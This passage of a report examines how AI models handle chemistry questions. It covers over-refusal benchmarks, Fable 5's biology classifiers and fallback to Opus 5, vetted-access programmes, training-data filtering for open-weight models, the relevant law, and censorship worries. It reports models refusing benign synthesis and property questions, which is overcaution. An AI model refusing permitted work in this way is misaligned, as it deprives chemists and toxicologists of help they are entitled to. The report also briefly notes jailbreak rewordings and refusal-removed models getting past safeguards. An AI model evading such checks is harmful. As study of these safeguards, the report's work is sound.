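| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one setting) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5's refusal rate rises with reasoning effort, but the trend disappears when interrupted answers are also counted. By that measure, about half of the harmless requests got no complete answer at low effort, compared with about 42% at high effort. The main difference is that at high effort, the model usually refused at the start. GPT-5.5 also looks less helpful by this measure, because its answers broke off more often than it refused.

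Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, refused nearly everything in this test but answered the property questions with 88 to 92% accuracy. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on the kind of request, and any question about how to make something is enough to trigger one. Fable 5's refusals also depended on the subject. It refused 38 of the 800 property questions at low effort, 60 at medium and 75 at high, and most of the refused questions concerned biologics. A likely reason is that Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports.

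Several strong models refused none of the benign requests, so a capable model doesn't have to refuse ordinary synthesis. But 200 requests are too few to rule out rare mistaken refusals. A model that refused 1.5% of such requests would still have about a one in 20 chance of refusing none of the 200.

### One score for two kinds of mistake

A refusal rate can't rank models, because a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing are both useless as safeguards. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the two sides in what they call an alignment index:

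`index = √(c × q)`

Here c is the share of benign requests that the model answers, and q is the share of controlled molecules that it refuses, averaged over the five controlled groups. If a model refuses 95% of benign requests and every controlled one, its c is 0.05 and its q is 1, so its index is √(0.05 × 1), or about 22%. An ordinary average of the two numbers would be much higher, at 52.5%. Muse Spark 1.1 is close to this example and scored about 23%. A model that refused nothing would score 0, and one of the 11 models came close to that. GPT-5.5 had the highest index, at about 85%, followed by Fable 5 at 84%, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 75%.

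The index gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, so it hides how often a model refuses benign requests, which is what matters most to a chemist. Suppose one model answers every benign request and refuses 70% of the controlled ones, while another answers 70% of the benign requests and refuses all the controlled ones. Both score 84%, but if a company's chemists sent 1,000 benign requests, the first model would refuse none and the second would refuse 300. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are one point apart on the index, yet Fable 5 failed to answer benign requests completely at least twice as often.

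### Known substances and their relatives

Wang and colleagues also calculated the index with a different set of controlled molecules, 201 compounds from Wikipedia's list of designer drugs. Most of these are close structural relatives of a controlled drug. GPT-5.5's score fell from about 85% to 67%, while Fable 5's fell from 84% to 80%. The benign half of the index did not change, so both drops come entirely from the unfamiliar designer drugs.

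Wang and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation. Training data contains a great deal about well-known substances, including that they are illegal or dangerous, and much less about their obscure relatives. If so, GPT-5.5 behaves rather like a control list that names chemicals one at a time, and can likewise miss close relatives of the chemicals it recognises.

The designer-drug set is a less clear test than the first one because it includes supposed memory enhancers and other compounds that no drug schedule covers, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should refuse those. Fable 5 may score better because it is better at chemistry, or because it tends to refuse anything that looks like a drug, which would fit its treatment of harmless molecules. Testing it on harmless molecules that closely resemble listed ones would help to separate these explanations, because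 a model that could tell the molecules apart would answer questions about the harmless ones.

Refusals also varied with the notation used for a molecule, which has no bearing on its risk. A safeguard should therefore first identify the molecule, as the control-list programs do, and then assess the request. This would also help legitimate users, because the response to a harmless compound would no longer depend on which database they copied it from.

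### How far to trust the figures

Fifty benign molecules is a small sample. The margin of error on Fable 5's 39% is about seven percentage points either way if its responses to different notations of the same molecule are independent, and about 14 if they are always the same. The large differences, such as the one between Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 5, are too big for this to matter, but the order of the models in the middle could easily change.

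The benchmark is proprietary, which keeps the questions out of training data but makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test or check how harmless the benign requests look. Onepot AI has a commercial interest in models that answer, and in its paper it describes refusals as a "nontrivial barrier" to work in chemistry and biology. The index has no obvious slant toward permissive models, since it penalizes them as severely as restrictive ones.

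The results also became outdated quickly. Days after the paper appeared, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on Fable 5, and it has since released newer versions of Fable and Opus.

A chemist loses little when a model refuses a question it would have answered poorly, and the models did answer some questions poorly. In another part of the benchmark, models had to compare 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in the catalyst and pick the catalyst that worked in each pair. None did significantly better than chance.

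### What worried researchers in 2024

Two years earlier, researchers were more concerned about wrong answers than about refusals. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines about 1,700 substances with more than 500 question templates to make over 30,000 test items. The items cover three tasks: stating a chemical's properties, judging whether a use of it is permissible, and describing how to make it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the health hazards of a poisonous pesticide, is told it is safe, and then needs treatment.

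The models of the time, up to GPT-4o, did little better than guessing on questions about properties and uses. Han and colleagues attribute the high F1 score of one small model, Vicuna, to a bias in how it guessed. If half the right answers in a set are "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 while answering only 50% of the questions correctly. The alignment index avoids a similar problem, because a model can't score well by giving everyone the same response.

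ChemSafetyBench could show little about over-refusal, because its property and use questions are all about hazardous chemicals and only 26% of its synthesis task covers safe ones, mostly from school textbooks. GPT-4o also graded the synthesis answers for safety and quality, which is a looser measure than counting the harmless requests a model refused. The two benchmarks use different questions, so their scores don't show how much models have improved. They do show that a model can fail a safety officer either by getting a hazard wrong or by refusing to discuss it.

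### Whose work the blocks interrupt

Scientists began complaining as soon as Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, but pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers after it emerged that questions about biological and chemical research would go to an older model. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, an article in The Register, reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" alone set off the safeguard. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research.

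These are striking cases from the first days after a launch, so they don't show how common the problem was. Chemistry teachers, toxicologists and emergency planners do not seem to have published similar accounts, so how the safeguards hinder their work has to be inferred from Anthropic's rules.

Toxicologists are the worst affected. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects where the safeguards catch a large share of requests, and advises against using the model for professional drug development. Teachers should have had fewer problems since August, because the new classifier is supposed to allow educational questions. Emergency planners fall in between. A planner who wants to know how far a chlorine leak could spread needs toxicity data, and the classifiers check attached files and search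 results as well as the question. A safety data sheet could therefore trigger a block even if the planner had asked only about evacuation routes.

Anthropic knowingly accepted this drawback because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. The first classifier therefore had a wide safety margin, so it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless but close to a sensitive subject. For the August update, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

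The improvement was mainly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic still deliberately blocks toxicology and molecular design. When the classifier blocks a toxicologist's legitimate question, the company can count that as a correct block of dual-use content, although the toxicologist would call it a false positive. A developer can therefore report a low false-positive rate even in a field where professionals find the model unusable.

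Advice for users has also changed. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, written for an earlier model, says the filters are not meant to block general science or education. It suggests that users explain their purpose, report the error or switch to the older Claude Sonnet 4. It also recommends avoiding biological and chemical topics in applications that don't need them, but this doesn't help chemists, whose work involves chemical topics.

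### When an older model answers instead

Switching became automatic with Fable 5. If a classifier blocks a request about chemistry or biology, Claude's apps send the request to Opus 5 in the same conversation and tell the user which model answered. The conversation then stays with Opus 5. The user can switch back, but the original request may trigger the classifier again while it remains in the conversation.

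For simple questions, this costs the user almost nothing. Wang and colleagues scored Fable 5 on the property questions in two ways, at high effort:

- 87.5% when refusals counted as wrong answers;
- 96.4% when Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused.

Opus 5 alone scored 95.9% and refused none of the benign synthesis requests. At low and medium effort, it did better than the combination. Wang and colleagues tested the models through the API with default settings, where Anthropic doesn't switch models unless the developer sets it up. Someone who asked the same things in the Claude app would probably have got an answer to nearly all of them.

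The loss is greater in difficult research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that lead to new discoveries, which is why the company lets it answer these questions. As a result, the users who most need Fable 5 are the most likely to be switched to Opus 5.

There is also a small financial cost. Anthropic charges for a request that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, then charges separately for the answer from Opus. It charges for the blocked request to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and justifies this partly by saying that the biology classifier has one of the lowest false-positive rates, but it doesn't publish the rate.

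The restriction can reach more users as more capable models are released. Opus 5 doesn't pass chemistry questions to another model, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and passes questions about dual-use toxicology and molecular design back to Opus 5. A toxicologist without special permission can keep working, but on an older model than a computational physicist would use.

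### Special permission and its terms

Developers offer some professionals a way around these blocks. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. OpenAI's best-known alternative is its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April as a research preview, and an update in September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription does not give access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for the company's main models.

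Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program.

| Route | What it provides | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | a specialised research model | organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement, for approved users; US university labs through a separate plan |
| OpenAI trusted access for biology | OpenAI's main models for life-science work | organisations that describe themselves and their intended uses |
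| OpenAI special access | more detailed answers on dual-use subjects | selected institutions with service agreements, after a review of their biosafety and security |
| Anthropic's verification programme | Claude models with looser biology safeguards | life-science organisations, for internal research and development |

Anthropic's most capable models for this work belong to its Mythos class. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a product listing, says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model and that only Fable has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

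Academic credentials alone may not give a chemist access to every model. In late August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered verified heads of academic and non-profit laboratories a plan that they could add their researchers to. Those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models for the time being, while the company worked with the US government on giving life-science professionals access to the Mythos class.

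A chemist doing ordinary synthesis may not need vetted access to a specialised model. The specialised GPT-Rosalind refused at most 2% of the benign requests, but the generally available GPT-5.6 Sol refused none outright. GPT-Rosalind also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the property questions, with 88.5% at high effort against 92.5%. Vetted access matters more for legitimate work with toxic or controlled substances.

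All four routes require an organisation, and nearly all expect it to do life-science research. A pharmaceutical company can meet those terms. A fire service planning for a chemical spill, a school, or a toxicologist who works alone and testifies in court would have more trouble, even though they may need reliable information about a dangerous substance and don't need to know how to make it.

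## What open-weight developers disclose about filtering, and what the rules require

Developers can't vet everyone who downloads an open-weight model, so filtering its training data matters more than it does for Claude or ChatGPT. Yet the developers of three recent open-weight models, gpt-oss, Beam and Apertus 1.5, have published very little about how they handled hazardous chemistry.

### What each developer filtered

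OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its model card, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. The card emphasises biosecurity. The filters presumably covered some chemistry too, but OpenAI doesn't specify which chemistry or how much text they removed. OpenAI had designed the filters for a model on its own servers, where other safeguards could catch what they missed, and it doesn't report tightening them for the open release.

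Reflection AI says it removed duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content from the training data for Beam. It also excluded practical material on cyberattacks, such as malware source code, but it doesn't report a similar filter for chemistry. The company says its future filtering will include detecting individual harms.

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes filters for personal data and toxic language, meaning abusive text, not text about poisons. The developers also dropped pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if they did so after the crawl. The report mentions no CBRN filter.

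| | gpt-oss | Beam | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for chemical hazards | probably, as part of CBRN | none named | none named |
| Other filtering | other harmful content | duplicates, personal data, sexual content, cyberattack material | personal data, toxic language, opted-out sites, restrictive licences |
| Method | filters reused from GPT-4o | automated detection and removal | toxicity filters, lists of excluded sites |
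| Share removed as hazardous chemistry | not published | none reported | none reported |
| What the developer measured | biological and chemical capability, mostly with biology tests | WMDP-Chem | WMDP as a whole, plus manual tests on weapons |
| What outsiders can't see | filter criteria and training data | details of the safety filters | criteria for the manual tests |

The developers of Apertus publish far more than the other two. Every dataset they used can be downloaded, along with the code that prepared it. Anyone with enough computing power could run a classifier over the corpus to estimate how much hazardous chemistry it contains, which is impossible for gpt-oss. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

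### How they judged the chemical risk

Reflection AI presents much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons for its open model, Beam. It reports seven automated tests and a trial with 20 people for biology, but presents only one benchmark for chemistry, WMDP-Chem, on which Beam scored below several other open models. Citing this result and outside evaluations, the company concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". It rates the chemical weapons risk as Limited, the same rating it gives Beam for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

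The conclusion may be right, but a multiple-choice score can't establish it. Beam's result shows that it recalls less of the tested material than competing models, but gives little idea of what someone could do with the material it still recalls.

Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a moderately skilled person who wants to build an indiscriminate weapon at home and asks the model how. They set aside biological weapons, which need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are hard to obtain and assemble. That left mainly chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. Refusals offer little protection on a downloaded model, so the team also tested versions that no longer refused.

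Those versions produced realistic-looking recipes. The team judged that none of the recipes it examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web, so it considered the models safe to release. Testers worked in five languages and found that the models refused less often in Serbian, the least common of the five, but this did not change the decision.

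These grounds are more relevant to real misuse than a benchmark score, because the testers examined what an attacker would receive. But readers can't check the testers' judgment, because Xu and colleagues don't give the number of test cases or describe how the testers compared the recipes with information on the web. They also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the institute that prompted the 2021 molecule experiment, but don't report what it found. The threat model also leaves out trained chemists, who could repair a flawed recipe, and the poisoning of a single person, even though most of the dangerous requests that OpenAI reportedly found in ChatGPT concerned poisons.

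The team also reports overall WMDP scores of 53.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 56.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model, but doesn't report chemistry separately from biology and computer security. Only about one WMDP question in nine concerns chemistry, so a 20-point rise in a model's chemistry score would raise its overall score by about two points if its other scores stayed the same.

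Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that the models are too weak to help much. The smaller model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that people had reworded to get past its safeguards. Safety training raised refusals on a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 3.6% to 81.5% in the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% in the larger. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the true rate of over-refusal is lower. Even so, honest users may run into many refusals, and a determined attacker could remove them.

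This defence will weaken as the models improve. A team that relied on it would have to repeat the manual tests for every release and might eventually need a filter.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

All three developers compared their model with what was already available to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Under Reflection AI's framework, a Limited rating means that the model doesn't noticeably help attackers more than comparable open models already do. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and concluded that it would not.

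The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If an attacker can already download Kimi K3, which contains more of the relevant chemical knowledge, withholding Beam would achieve little and deprive honest users of a useful model.

Comparing each new model with the best existing open model works less well over many releases. Nobody can recall published weights, so the baseline never falls. Suppose every developer accepts a model that scores up to three percentage points higher on a hazard test than the best open model. If the best score starts at 60%, five such releases could raise it to 75% without any developer judging that its own model made a material difference.

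The same reasoning weakens the case for filtering. A developer who removes hazardous chemistry bears all the expense and loss of knowledge, while an attacker uses a rival's unfiltered model instead. Filtering would do more good if every developer of strong open models did it, which is an argument for a common rule.

Xu and colleagues compared their models' answers with the web instead of with other models. This baseline is steadier because it doesn't rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. It can still understate the risk, since a model, unlike a web page, can explain a difficult text and answer follow-up questions.

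The choice of baseline also determines what a trial can show. In Reflection AI's biology trial, ten novices used only Beam and ten used only Kimi K3. Most in each group scored zero. The trial could detect a difference between the two models, but it had no group that used only a search engine, so it couldn't measure how much more either model helped than a search engine alone.

### What the law requires

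No European or American law appears to require developers to filter dual-use chemistry out of training data. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. The Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It includes filtering training data among its example mitigations, along with others such as teaching models to refuse and screening requests, so a company can comply without filtering. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

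These duties may not apply to the models discussed here. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The usual rule of thumb for training compute puts pretraining at about a third of that amount for Beam and about 70% for the larger Apertus model. Beam's later training also counts and was unusually extensive, so its total could exceed the threshold.

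European disclosure rules are also loose. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they can complete it without saying whether they filtered hazardous chemistry, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. Regulators can ask for more detail on how a developer processed its data. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice may publish shortened safety reports and leave out details that would undermine a safeguard. Xu and colleagues published their own training data summary and, voluntarily, a document based on the Code's transparency and copyright provisions.

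In the United States, federal criminal law bans knowingly helping someone make a chemical weapon. It also bans teaching someone to make one if the teacher intends or knows that the person will use it in a violent crime. These laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and they don't set rules for how developers prepare training data. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

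Some states have gone further:

- California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical weapons. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, so it probably doesn't reach any of the three releases.
- California's AB 2013 took effect on the same day and covers generative AI more broadly. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and for what purpose.
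- New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

AB 2013 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose filtering. But a developer could probably comply with one general sentence about removing harmful content, without specifying which chemical information it removed. The state laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state regulation of AI.

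### The censorship objection

Requiring developers to filter training data would raise another problem. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods for keeping harmful knowledge out of a model work equally well on knowledge that a government or company finds inconvenient. For example, a keyword filter can remove text about a historical event, and a classifier can remove text that expresses a particular viewpoint. Of the methods they compare, filtering pretraining data requires the most computing power and expertise, but it also changes the model most deeply. A model trained without any text about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later.

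The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese AI companies remove problematic information from training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords. Chinese censorship can also affect other countries' models. Researchers have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

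Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop, and they accept that some filtering prevents serious harm. They use "misuse" only for uses that violate human rights, including access to information, or that serve a few powerful actors at the public's expense, so a filter for nerve-agent procedures would not count. They worry that a government could use the same legal powers to widen the definition of harmful content, perhaps in the name of national security.

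Chemistry has an advantage because nearly every state has agreed on a public list of chemical weapons. A developer could commit to removing only working procedures for chemicals in Schedule 1. An auditor could then check whether the filter also removes other material, such as histories of chemical warfare or the OPCW's findings about attacks in Syria. Those findings are unwelcome to some governments, and they name warfare agents so often that a badly designed filter could censor them by accident.

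An audit protects the public only if the auditor is independent. Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their policies and data at least to independent auditors, but they acknowledge that nobody has worked out what to do when the state is the censor. For such cases, they propose standard tests that outsiders can run on any model to detect suppressed information. These tests could show that a model lacks information about an event, but not whether a filter is the reason.

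### What a published blocklist would give away

Publishing a chemistry filter would let outsiders check it, but could also help attackers. A blocklist of names from the treaty schedules would add little to what is already public. A more precise list might include unscheduled relatives of known agents, or technical phrases that rarely appear outside dangerous procedures, and would show an attacker what experts consider important. A published classifier could be worse, because anyone could use it to rank a large collection of papers by hazard and read the most hazardous first.

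Developers already withhold other safety material that could help malicious users. Xu and colleagues keep the criteria for their manual tests private for this reason, though they offer the review on request. In Reflection AI's biology trial, the experts left several key steps out of the marking scheme in case it became a hazard.

A developer could safely publish most of what outsiders need to know, including definitions of the categories it removed, the share of text removed from each field, and how often the filter wrongly flagged toxicology papers, safety data sheets and histories. *Deep Ignorance* reports the share of documents removed and some of its filter's error rates, and none of those numbers would help anyone make a weapon. Auditors could privately examine the filter's exact terms and a sample of the deleted documents.

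This compromise would be hardest for Apertus. Its developers publish their data sources and processing code so that others can repeat the work. If they added a chemical weapons filter and published it too, anyone could run it on the public sources and collect the documents it removed. The developers would have to keep the filter secret or accept that it could help people find dangerous text.
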